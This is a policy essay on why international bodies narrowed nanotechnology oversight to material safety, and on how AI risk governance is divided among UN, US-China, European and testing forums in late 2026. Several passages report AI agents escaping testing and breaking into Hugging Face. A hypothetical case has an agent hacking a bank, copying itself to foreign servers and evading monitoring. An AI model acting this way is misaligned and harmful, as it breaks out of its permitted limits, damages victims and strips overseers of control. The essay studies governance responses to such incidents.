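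National work is similarly concrete. In the year to mid-2025, Canada set conditions on a type of carbon nanotube to protect people from inhaling it, according to the OECD's latest collection of country reports. The same collection describes a study in which Austrian researchers shredded batteries to see whether recycling releases nanotubes. Shredding did release them, but the concentration in the laboratory stayed below the recommended US workplace limit of one microgram per cubic metre. *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency received one notification of a nanoscale substance under its reporting rule, which brought the total to 90.

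The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, formed its Technical Committee 229 on nanotechnologies in 2005. Fourteen countries attended its first meeting. *Building the Nano Standards Frontier* (2025), published by ANSI, the US member of ISO, reports that twenty years later the committee had 39 participating members and 18 observers, and had published 114 standards, with 40 more in preparation. China leads one of the five working groups, so the committee includes a major producer that has not joined the OECD's recommendation.

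The committee remains active, though not all its members attend meetings. Twenty participating members attended its November 2025 meeting in Incheon, South Korea, five more than the year before, according to the *Nanotechnology Newsletter* (2026) of AIST, a Japanese research institute. The committee is preparing task groups on advanced materials and on the overlap between nanotechnology and biology. Its output in April 2026 included ISO's *Nanotechnologies — Nomenclature — General* (2026), a set of naming rules.

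At the UN, nanotechnology was discussed in the Strategic Approach to International Chemicals Management, a voluntary framework in which governments, companies and campaigners worked together. *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) suggested that the framework's mandate was broad enough that it might create a body to work on a treaty. It never created one, and in 2023 governments replaced it with the Global Framework on Chemicals, another voluntary framework on chemicals and waste.

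### Why the larger worry dropped out

The simplest explanation for this narrowing is doubt about feasibility. ISO and the OECD work by consensus, and their members would have struggled to agree on rules for a machine that a Nobel laureate had called impossible. *Transnational Models for Regulation of Nanotechnology* (Marchant and Sylvester, 2006) described the whole field, including the parts whose feasibility nobody disputed, as "mostly forecast and fervent hope".

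The definition of the field also changed who had a say in it. In 2000 the White House launched its national programme, with $497 million, partly on the promise of building products up from atoms and molecules. But the usual official definition is based on size, and Jacobstein points out that size alone would include most of chemistry. Chemists and materials scientists could therefore apply for the money. They soon had far more at stake in the word "nanotechnology" than Drexler's followers did, and they had no reason to want it associated with the destruction of the biosphere.

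Fear of a public backlash is harder to document, because few officials would put it in writing. European consumers had recently rejected genetically modified food, and Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester cited that dispute as something to avoid. Jacobstein admits that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult" when Foresight tried to get other organisations to adopt its guidelines. A 2009 report on the ethics of nanotechnology, published by the Pew Charitable Trusts, lists "The Point Is to Secure Public Acceptance" as one of three misconceptions about the subject. This evidence suggests that people who raised molecular manufacturing put themselves at a disadvantage, though it does not prove that a funder kept the subject off anybody's agenda.

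Toxicity, by contrast, was a problem officials could act on. A laboratory can measure how much of a powder becomes airborne and what it does to lung tissue, and a ministry can set a limit. Toxicology is an early priority even in Foresight's guidelines. A working party can also justify its funding to its members by publishing a test every year or two.

Once the work had gone to chemicals and standards bodies, their mandates kept it narrow. Chemicals law deals with how a substance affects people who touch, swallow or inhale it. A nanofactory would be a machine, and the danger would come from its products, so it could pass every OECD test and still produce missiles. When the working party widened its remit after 2018, it added "other advanced materials", which its chemists were likely to encounter next.

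This last cause probably did the most to make the narrowing permanent. Doubts about feasibility might have faded as experiments improved, and public anxiety did fade, but neither change would have led a chemicals committee to study weapons.

### Whether any body has the mandate now

As of December 2026, no intergovernmental body appears to have an explicit mandate for molecular manufacturing. The OECD describes its working party's programme as "limited mainly to the chemicals sector" (reprinted in Chemycal's *Developments in Delegations on the Safety of Manufactured Nanomaterials*). The World Health Organization deals with health and the UN Environment Programme with the environment. A UNESCO commission of scholars discusses the ethics of new technologies, including nanotechnology, but Wilson and Baum thought it unlikely to draft a treaty on the subject.

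ISO's committee comes closest in its stated scope, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/TC 229* gives as including the "understanding and control of matter and processes at the nanoscale". That fairly describes what a nanofactory would do. Foresight tried to make use of this scope by joining the US advisory group in 2005, where its representative, David Forrest, pressed for definitions of molecular systems that followed Drexler's. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* reports that by about 2008 the terminology group had included a branch for "nanosystems", but had put off developing it until ISO could recruit people with the right expertise. After three years, members had not yet ratified a definition of "nanotechnology" itself. In any case, a standard vocabulary would not stop anyone from building a weapon, and ISO is not strictly an intergovernmental body.

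On the military side, the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva received a list of possible topics, including new types of weapons of mass destruction, when the UN set it up in its present form in 1978. Howard pointed out that molecular weapons would fit under that item, but he found the item dormant and the conference deadlocked. The UN General Assembly and Security Council could also discuss molecular manufacturing, as they could almost any threat to peace, but being able to take up a subject is quite different from having staff who follow it.

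### Good priorities or a gap

There is a strong case that governments got their priorities right. Thousands of consumer products are sold as containing nanomaterials, and workers handle the powders, whereas no nanofactory exists. Early rules might also have covered the wrong technology. Discussion at Foresight's workshop centred on self-copying assemblers, and Jacobstein later had to add a guideline to account for Drexler and Phoenix's 2004 case for factories without them. A detailed treaty signed in 2000 would have been much harder to amend than these guidelines.

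The case for calling it a gap depends on how long governments need to prepare. The World Health Assembly asked for a study of a possible tobacco treaty in 1995 and adopted one eight years later, in 2003, even though doctors had known for decades that tobacco was harmful. If governments waited until molecular manufacturing looked five years away, the point at which Gubrud expected a race, and then moved as fast as they did on tobacco, they would finish three years too late. They could probably agree on a bare framework and bring it into force within five years, since the climate convention took 18 months to negotiate and entered into force two years after it opened for signature. Binding limits on weapons would be much harder, especially if AI had shortened the warning.

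These two readings conflict less than they seem to. Governments have good reason not to regulate molecular manufacturing while it has no product, but they still need someone to monitor the field, because the argument for waiting assumes that they will notice when regulation is needed. Monitoring would cost very little. A few specialists could read the published experiments each year and report on which reactions now work reliably, how fast the instruments run, and whether anyone has built a machine that makes its own parts.

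Official attention might itself start a race, because a government that hears of a decisive weapon may decide to build it. This is a serious objection to a crash programme, but a much weaker one to a public review of published papers, which any defence ministry can already read. The review would miss secret work, but open research would still show roughly what had become possible.

When researchers began placing carbon on silicon at chosen positions in 2026, no international body was responsible for telling governments whether this mattered. For now, that job is left to anyone who chooses to do it. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profits working explicitly on atomically precise manufacturing and its policy, and little academic attention to it, even though related laboratory fields were active. The OECD plans its next review of the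 nanomaterials recommendation for about 2035, or earlier if developments in the field call for one, but the field in question is the safety testing of materials.

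## How AI risk is divided among forums in late 2026

So many international bodies work on AI that their work overlaps, while none covers molecular manufacturing. Between September and November 2026, ministers and heads of government discussed the risks of frontier AI in New York, Washington, Paris, Shenzhen and Bridgetown, Barbados. No two of these meetings had the same members.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's September debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, put the figure at 135 leaders, as reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He may have counted other meetings in the same week. On either count, most governments now talk about AI, but very few have any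 power over the companies that build the most capable models.

Nearly all of this diplomacy consists of information exchange, shared scientific assessment or soft law. No international body can send inspectors into an American or Chinese AI laboratory.

### The United Nations

In 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but can't make rules. The plan was for two of its 40 members to share the chair, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, a brief on agents in September, and a brief on 22 November about what countries need to manage AI. The November brief encourages governments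 to test AI systems in their own languages. allAfrica (2026) reports that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles.

The panel's main weakness is that it can't make a company hand over records. It therefore had to rely on other people's accounts of the 2026 agent incident, and it might never hear of a similar incident if the company involved didn't disclose it.

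The Global Dialogue is open to governments and other interested groups. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Its agenda covers safe AI development, capacity gaps in developing countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's effects on economies and societies, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A yearly meeting cannot settle all of these issues, and the Dialogue has no binding authority.

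Its clearest result so far is attendance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Their presence has some value because a deal among a few rich states would eventually need them to join.

The UN had received a more ambitious plan in May 2025. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, had asked an expert panel chaired by the futurist Jerome Glenn for advice on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel's report, *Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, recommended an observatory to track progress, a certification system, a framework convention, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The former presidents can advise governments but have no vote in the Assembly. The Scientific Panel does some of what the experts wanted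 from an observatory, but the UN has since set up nothing like the agency.

The Security Council has much more power than any of these bodies. Its 15 members can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, unless one of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes them. On 23 September, France used its turn as the Council's president to hold the first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. The Council deals with threats to international peace, so France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

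Four outsiders briefed the Council, among them the head of Hugging Face, the company the agents had broken into. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what the other three proposed. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also wanted fast reporting, with secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn one another. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed ways for states to evaluate frontier models, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

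The two executives have an interest in common standards, which would also apply to their competitors. But Bengio has no such products to sell, and he asked for nearly the same thing as Altman on incident reporting.

Such a briefing lets members hear experts and state positions without having to agree on anything. The Council returned to AI on 24 November, when Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). That meeting dealt with AI and drones in war, which is a different problem from loss of control.

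### The American objection and the Chinese position

The United States objects to international control of AI on principle. At the Security Council in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said his government totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later, after the agent incident, he told the Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language news report). In Shenzhen in November, President Trump again opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

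The US government is willing to join international talks, but it resists any institution that could tell American companies what to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris meeting in November, and Washington planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown.

There is a reasonable case for its position. A global body might slow American laboratories, which are subject to lawsuits and press scrutiny, without being able to check what Chinese ones were doing. This is an argument against weak verification and international control, but a much weaker one against a duty to tell other countries about an accident.

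China's public position is nearly the opposite. In May its foreign ministry said that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together to improve AI governance. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that countries should cooperate more closely and give equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises his position as a call for shared global governance. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control.

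China is also building its own group of partners. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China risks little by supporting global governance while American opposition blocks it, and it has yet to show that it would let foreigners inspect its laboratories. Its support could still be sincere, and the best test would be whether it offers to allow inspections.

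Russia sided with neither. Its deputy ambassador said that people must stay in control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls and that any international talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus. The United States and Russia both want controls to stay national and both hold vetoes, so a binding Council decision on frontier AI looks very unlikely for now.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

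The smallest forum, direct talks between the United States and China, may matter most because the leading AI companies are mainly American and Chinese. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

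The two governments describe the dialogue differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the two leaders had agreed to use that term (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). China's announcement refers only to artificial intelligence (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The channel depends on both sides agreeing about what counts as a serious incident, which may be harder if officials can't agree on a name for the subject, though the difference may only be a stylistic preference.

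On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

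China had said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But as of 5 December neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials, so it is unclear whether the round took place. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

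The Shenzhen meeting did produce one new commitment. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. The narrower version would leave out most uses of AI in war, such as picking out a single target. Even so, it goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which was only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

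A government that sends a warning through the incident channel admits that one of its companies has lost control of a model, and may reveal what the model can do. Each side will therefore be tempted to wait until it is sure, which could be too late for the warning to help. Regular contact might reduce this temptation, because officials who already know one another are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. A channel without known staff or rules is a poor start on that habit, but it is far better than improvising during a crisis.

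### Declarations by willing governments

Other governments have tried to set expectations without waiting for the two leaders. In September the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, signed the first version. By 20 November the number of countries had risen to 32. The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

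The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability. Such an institution would be one of the strongest forms of international coordination. So many governments could sign because "explore" doesn't oblige any of them to create one.

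President Macron of France, by contrast, brought in the companies. About 50 people attended his meeting on 9 November, in Paris or by video, and it produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. Macron said they had also made commitments on sharing alerts after serious incidents and on developers' responsibility.

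Six countries signed the Paris Call at first, and all but France had already signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta did not sign, and none of the ten is Chinese. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

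The Paris Call includes several American laboratories even though the US government did not join. Its signatories promise shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no common limit on acceptable risk, so a company could find its model dangerous and release it anyway without clearly breaking a promise. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the call lacks enforcement power.

As a remedy, Macron later argued in a video message to the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Trade restrictions helped the Montreal Protocol in a similar way, by making it costly to stay out. The threat would put pressure on companies if the whole European Union adopted it, but a few small markets acting alone could lose access to the best models. The requirement would also do nothing about a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

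The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November, was aimed at countries that don't build frontier models. The UN and Barbados co-hosted it and expected about 150 participants, including ministers, company leaders, heads of safety institutes and Chinese experts. They left military AI off the agenda and did not plan to negotiate a text. At the close, Guterres called on UN members to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risk. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not apply these measures alone. He wants the framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

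A one-year timeline is realistic only because the proposal is modest. Gill had described it beforehand as a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems, adding that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Its modesty may also make Washington more willing to tolerate it. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to secure the votes and funding.

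### The testing institutes

Most of the forums ask for common testing, and an international network of national AI safety institutes already does some of it. These institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, often with access that companies give them voluntarily. The network launched at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not one of its ten founding members, which were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

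The members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model and compare results. These have included tests in different languages and tests of agents. This slow, technical work has probably done more for common standards than most declarations. If two institutes get different results for the same model, governments can't yet agree on a threshold for danger, because they would disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

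In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name suits an American government that is wary of regulation. It also describes the work fairly well, because a member institute can measure how good a model is at hacking, but the network can't stop a company from releasing it.

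### Following one incident

A hypothetical case illustrates the gaps between these forums. In Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Suppose an agent that an American company is testing escapes, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer, breaks into a bank in Barbados and stops its payments. The case is harder if the agent has also copied itself to rented servers in Germany and China.

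| Who | How they would probably find out | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The company | From its own monitoring, if the agent has not evaded it | Shut down the agent on its own servers |
| Barbados | From the bank, when payments fail | Disconnect the bank, ask for help, sue the company |
| United States | From the company or from Barbados | Press the company for facts and warn China |
| China | From the United States, over the new channel | Shut down the copy on Chinese servers |
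| Germany | From the company, another government or the press | Shut down the copy on German servers |
| Testing institutes | From the company or their own governments | Test the model, if the company gives access |
| Scientific Panel | From published accounts | Explain later what went wrong |
| Security Council | From any UN member | Order a response, unless a permanent member vetoes it |

Barbados, the victim, might notice the damage before anyone else but not learn the cause until everyone else has. It is not part of the channel between the United States and China. If the company signed the Paris Call, it has promised to help improve the sharing of alerts, but Google and Meta haven't promised even that. The Finnish and Norwegian call asks for shared reporting but doesn't set up a place to send the reports.

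The breach of Australia's health database shows how informal the present arrangement is. The prime minister announced it at a press conference in New York, on the day the Security Council met. Australia is wealthy and has close ties to Washington, but a poorer country might not be able to work out what had happened. High-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cited.

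Mottley also wants governments to have a "kill switch", so that a country buying access to a model can cut it off in an emergency. This would help if the bank's own AI system went wrong, but not against the agent that broke in, because Barbados never bought that agent.

Stopping the agent completely would require the company, Germany and China to act at about the same time, and no small forum includes all three. The United States can warn China over their channel and reach Germany through ordinary diplomacy, but it would have to decide to do both. Only the UN has all four countries as members, but its AI bodies are designed for study and discussion. The Scientific Panel's brief and the Council's meeting both came about two months after the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is quick for the UN but far too slow to contain software that copies itself.

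The response would probably go better in practice than the table suggests. Security specialists in different countries already know one another, cloud companies can shut down rented servers without a treaty, and the company would have strong reasons to ask for help. Having several forums also means that an American veto in one does not end the work in the others. Twelve countries joined the Finnish and Norwegian call in two months, which would have been impossible if the United States and China had needed to approve the text first.

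None of these forums imposes a duty to warn a country that is being harmed. Governments agreed on such a duty for nuclear accidents in 1986, when they adopted a convention on early notification five months after the Chernobyl explosion. An equivalent for AI would need a definition of a serious incident, a deadline and an office staffed around the clock. Bengio and Altman have both asked for most of this. Washington has the least reason to refuse this kind of common rule, because it would give no international body control over American AI.

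## Offices that would assess all the threats together

Governments have many bodies that deal with AI and several that deal with nanomaterials. None has much reason to compare its risk with other risks, or to look for dangers outside every mandate, such as molecular manufacturing. An office that assessed all the catastrophic threats together could do both. The United States has tried a version of this domestically. The UN received a proposal for such an office in 2021 but has so far adopted much weaker measures.

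### Who covers which threat

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) is the widest survey of the international arrangements. Rhodes and Kemp did the work in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation, and counted a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population. They examined eight hazards: AI, asteroid impacts, climate change, nuclear war, supervolcanoes, pandemics together with biological and chemical weapons, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), and risks that nobody has identified yet.

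For each hazard, Rhodes and Kemp looked at treaties, international organisations, and networks of scientists and campaigners, which do most of the work in some fields. They then judged what these arrangements covered, what they left out and which problems most needed attention.

How well governments prepare for a threat has little to do with how likely it is. A supervolcano erupts about once every 17,000 years, while an asteroid causes a global catastrophe about once every several hundred thousand years. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group of space agencies that plans how to deflect them, while no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk. This is probably partly because a spacecraft might deflect an asteroid, whereas nobody knows how to stop an eruption. But early warnings and food reserves could still help people.

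Coverage is also uneven between similar weapons. In 2019 the body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty had about 500 staff and a yearly budget of around €70 million, while the biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people. Many treaties covered climate change and nuclear weapons, but Rhodes and Kemp thought most of them were too weak for the size of the danger. They found that no international law directly governed the development of very capable AI. Governments have since created the UN's scientific panel and other forums for AI, but none has binding controls.

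Above all, Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee catastrophic risks or coordinate responses to them. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which might seem suited to the role, concentrates on smaller natural disasters. This gap matters because very different disasters can have the same effects. A large asteroid, a supervolcano and a nuclear war could each darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world, so the same food reserves would help after any of them.

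Combining two technologies may also create new dangers. If an AI system designed a workable set of molecular tools, for example, the UN's AI panel and the OECD's chemists might each reasonably leave it to the other to assess.

Nanotechnology is not one of the eight hazards, and it hardly counts as an unidentified risk, since Drexler described its dangers in 1986. Rhodes and Kemp took most of their categories from the foundation's 2018 report, so they began their search for gaps with a list that already omitted nanotechnology.

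### What the United States asked for and what it got

In December 2022 the US enacted the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment with senior officials from across the government, including the Treasury, the military and NASA. Their report to Congress must estimate the total risk over the next 30 years, forecast whether it will rise or fall, and list the potential threats, even very unlikely ones. The first report was due within a year, and a new one is due every ten years after that. The Act's examples of threats include "emerging technologies", a phrase broad enough to cover molecular manufacturing.

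The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the analysis to a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. A footnote narrows "emerging technologies" to AI and synthetic biology, and the report covers synthetic biology under pandemics. It therefore does not assess nanotechnology, and the footnote does not explain why. The researchers may have thought the evidence too thin, but Congress had asked for a list that included even very unlikely threats.

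They concluded that human activity had been raising the overall risk and would probably keep raising it for a decade, while the risk from asteroids and volcanoes was no higher than before.

Willis and colleagues chose not to focus on probabilities, perhaps because the available estimates vary so widely. They put the yearly chance of a supereruption at 6.7 × 10^-5, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. The estimates they found for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. If the risk is spread evenly, 80 per cent over a century is about 38 per cent over 30 years. Assuming that any nuclear war would be a global catastrophe, the total that Congress wanted could therefore be well under 1 per cent or well over a third, depending on which estimate of nuclear war one accepts. This total excludes AI, for which they found little empirical evidence and little rigorous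 modelling.

Comparing the quality of the evidence was more useful. Willis and colleagues advise governments to write detailed plans where the evidence is adequate and to pay for research where it is not. This is good advice for volcanoes, which have a geological record, but for a new weapon or a new kind of AI, the evidence may become adequate only after the first disaster. Willis and colleagues partly allow for this by also recommending that governments adapt their planning to uncertainty that research can't remove.

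The paper's table of possible measures marked response and recovery as not applicable to AI because nobody could say how a catastrophe would unfold. That was too pessimistic. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in 2026, companies could disconnect servers, restore clean copies and warn other possible victims. Some of these measures would also be worth planning for a much larger failure.

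The Act goes further than most such schemes because it requires officials to act on the risk. The U.S. Code requires them to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans. They must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must then test the strategy in an exercise, and Congress must receive a report on the results. These assumptions are useful whatever caused the disaster, so the strategy might help after a nanotechnology attack, even though RAND did not study that threat.

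However, the plans mostly concern what happens after a disaster. The Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. If a future assessment found that a laboratory was about to release something extremely dangerous, the Act would not require anyone to stop the release.

FEMA is also an unstable place to put this work. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for dissolving the agency in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also notes that the agency has reported staff shortages and a lack of disaster funds, and that a council Trump set up to review it delivered its final recommendations in May 2026.

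The timetable suits volcanic risk much better than AI risk. RAND's assessment came out in 2024, and the law does not require the next report until about 2033. An assessment written two years before the first serious escape by AI agents could remain the official one for most of a decade, unless somebody updates it.

Britain makes one department responsible for each major risk. The government keeps a classified assessment of national risks and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For the 2023 edition, officials assessed accidents and natural disasters over the next five years and deliberate attacks over the next two. They used the highest grade of harm, "catastrophic", for events that would, for example, kill more than 1,000 people. They listed AI among the long-term problems, which they did not score. The British system makes it easier than the American one to know whom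 to blame for poor preparation. But it gives the same top grade to a very bad flood and the end of civilisation, and its two-year forecast of attacks would leave out any weapon that is ten years away.

Either country could improve its own system fairly cheaply, but could not tell other governments what to watch for or expect them to accept its judgement of a rival's technology.

### The proposed UN Office on Strategic Threats

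The Millennium Project, a network of futurists based in Washington, wanted the UN to assess all the threats together for everyone. The idea came out of a 24-hour online conference in March 2021 with about a thousand experts from 65 countries. The Millennium Project's *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021) contains an open letter to Secretary-General António Guterres and a memo describing a UN Office on Strategic Threats. The signatories included Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, and Oscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

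The memo lists ten threats to human survival:

- one person creating and using a weapon of mass destruction, most likely with synthetic biology
- loss of control over future AI
- nuclear escalation and proliferation
- uncontrollable pandemics
- catastrophic global warming
- an asteroid collision
- a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field
- solar gamma-ray bursts
- malicious nanotechnology, including grey goo
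- an accident at a particle accelerator

Of the schemes considered at the UN or in Washington, this is the only one that names both AI and nanotechnology. Its list is a poor guide to what an office should study, because it is not in order of likelihood and some of the entries are doubtful. For example, the gamma-ray bursts that might harm life on Earth would come from other stars, not from the Sun. When The Millennium Project repeated the appeal in a press release that September, it replaced global warming with the release of poisonous hydrogen sulphide from oxygen-depleted oceans, an extreme possible result of warming.

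The entry on nanotechnology is also too narrow. "Malicious" describes a terrorist, or a state that releases grey goo as a weapon, but it does not obviously cover an arms race between frightened governments, which is the more plausible danger. An office that took its brief literally could overlook that danger while spending years on grey goo.

The proposed functions are easier to defend. The office would identify and monitor long-term threats, look for ways they might combine, bring together studies from around the world and coordinate research. It would serve governments, international agencies and the public. The letter covers only information and research, but the memo also mentions coordinating efforts to prevent the threats. That is a much bigger job, because preventing nuclear escalation or loss of control of AI means influencing what governments and companies do. Neither document gives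 the office power to obtain information or require a reply, or specifies its budget, its size or how it would choose its experts.

The letter asked only for a feasibility study, which could have settled these questions. Its signatories wanted the General Assembly to pass a resolution that September directing UN staff to carry out the study. Glenn, who runs The Millennium Project and later chaired the expert panel on AGI, argued that immediate crises always crowd out concern for humanity's long-term future, so somebody needed to work only on that.

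The timing made success unlikely. The group posted the letter in June but did not deliver it to Guterres until 2 September, less than two weeks before the Assembly's new session opened. The 200 experts also needed a government to propose a resolution for them.

The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022) reports that Guterres then asked Glenn to meet the head of the strategic planning unit in his office and the staff carrying out "Our Common Agenda", his plan for reforming the UN. They discussed a survey of experts on how to put the plan's ideas about foresight into practice. In March 2022 Glenn told the signatories that the main idea of their proposal was now in the UN's plan, and urged them to get their governments to support it.

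This was a generous reading. "Our Common Agenda" called for better definitions of extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and said governments should act without waiting for them. It also promised regular reports on strategic foresight and global risk. But it came out on 10 September 2021, eight days after the letter reached Guterres, so the letter probably had little influence on it. A periodic report is also much less than a permanent office, since the people who write it can return to other work after publishing it. As of December 2026, no government appears to have put the feasibility study to a vote.

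### What the UN adopted instead

"Our Common Agenda" also proposed an Emergency Platform to respond to what the UN calls complex global shocks, meaning sudden disasters with effects so wide that states can't cope alone. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes the platform as a way to bring the necessary parties together automatically. It would save the time that governments usually lose deciding who should meet at the start of a crisis.

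In the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), Guterres assured governments that the platform would not be a permanent body. Kosolapova, a policy adviser, quotes the brief's description of it as "a set of protocols that could be activated" after a shock. The platform would therefore do nothing until a disaster had begun. That might be soon enough for a famine, or for software that many companies could help to shut down, but it would be too late for an arms race or for a machine that could consume the biosphere in weeks.

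Governments would not accept even this. Ten days before the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024, Guterres complained that the world had "no effective global response to new and even existential threats", the news site Space War reported. The summit adopted the Pact for the Future, a declaration that commits governments to a long list of actions. One of them, according to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, is to "consider approaches" to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks. This work must stay within existing authorities and not duplicate what other UN bodies do. By the April 2025 deadline, the UN had set up an internal task team to explore the options.

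Under a late draft of the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), heads of government would review the whole Pact at the start of the Assembly session that opens in September 2028. That is seven years after Guterres first proposed the platform.

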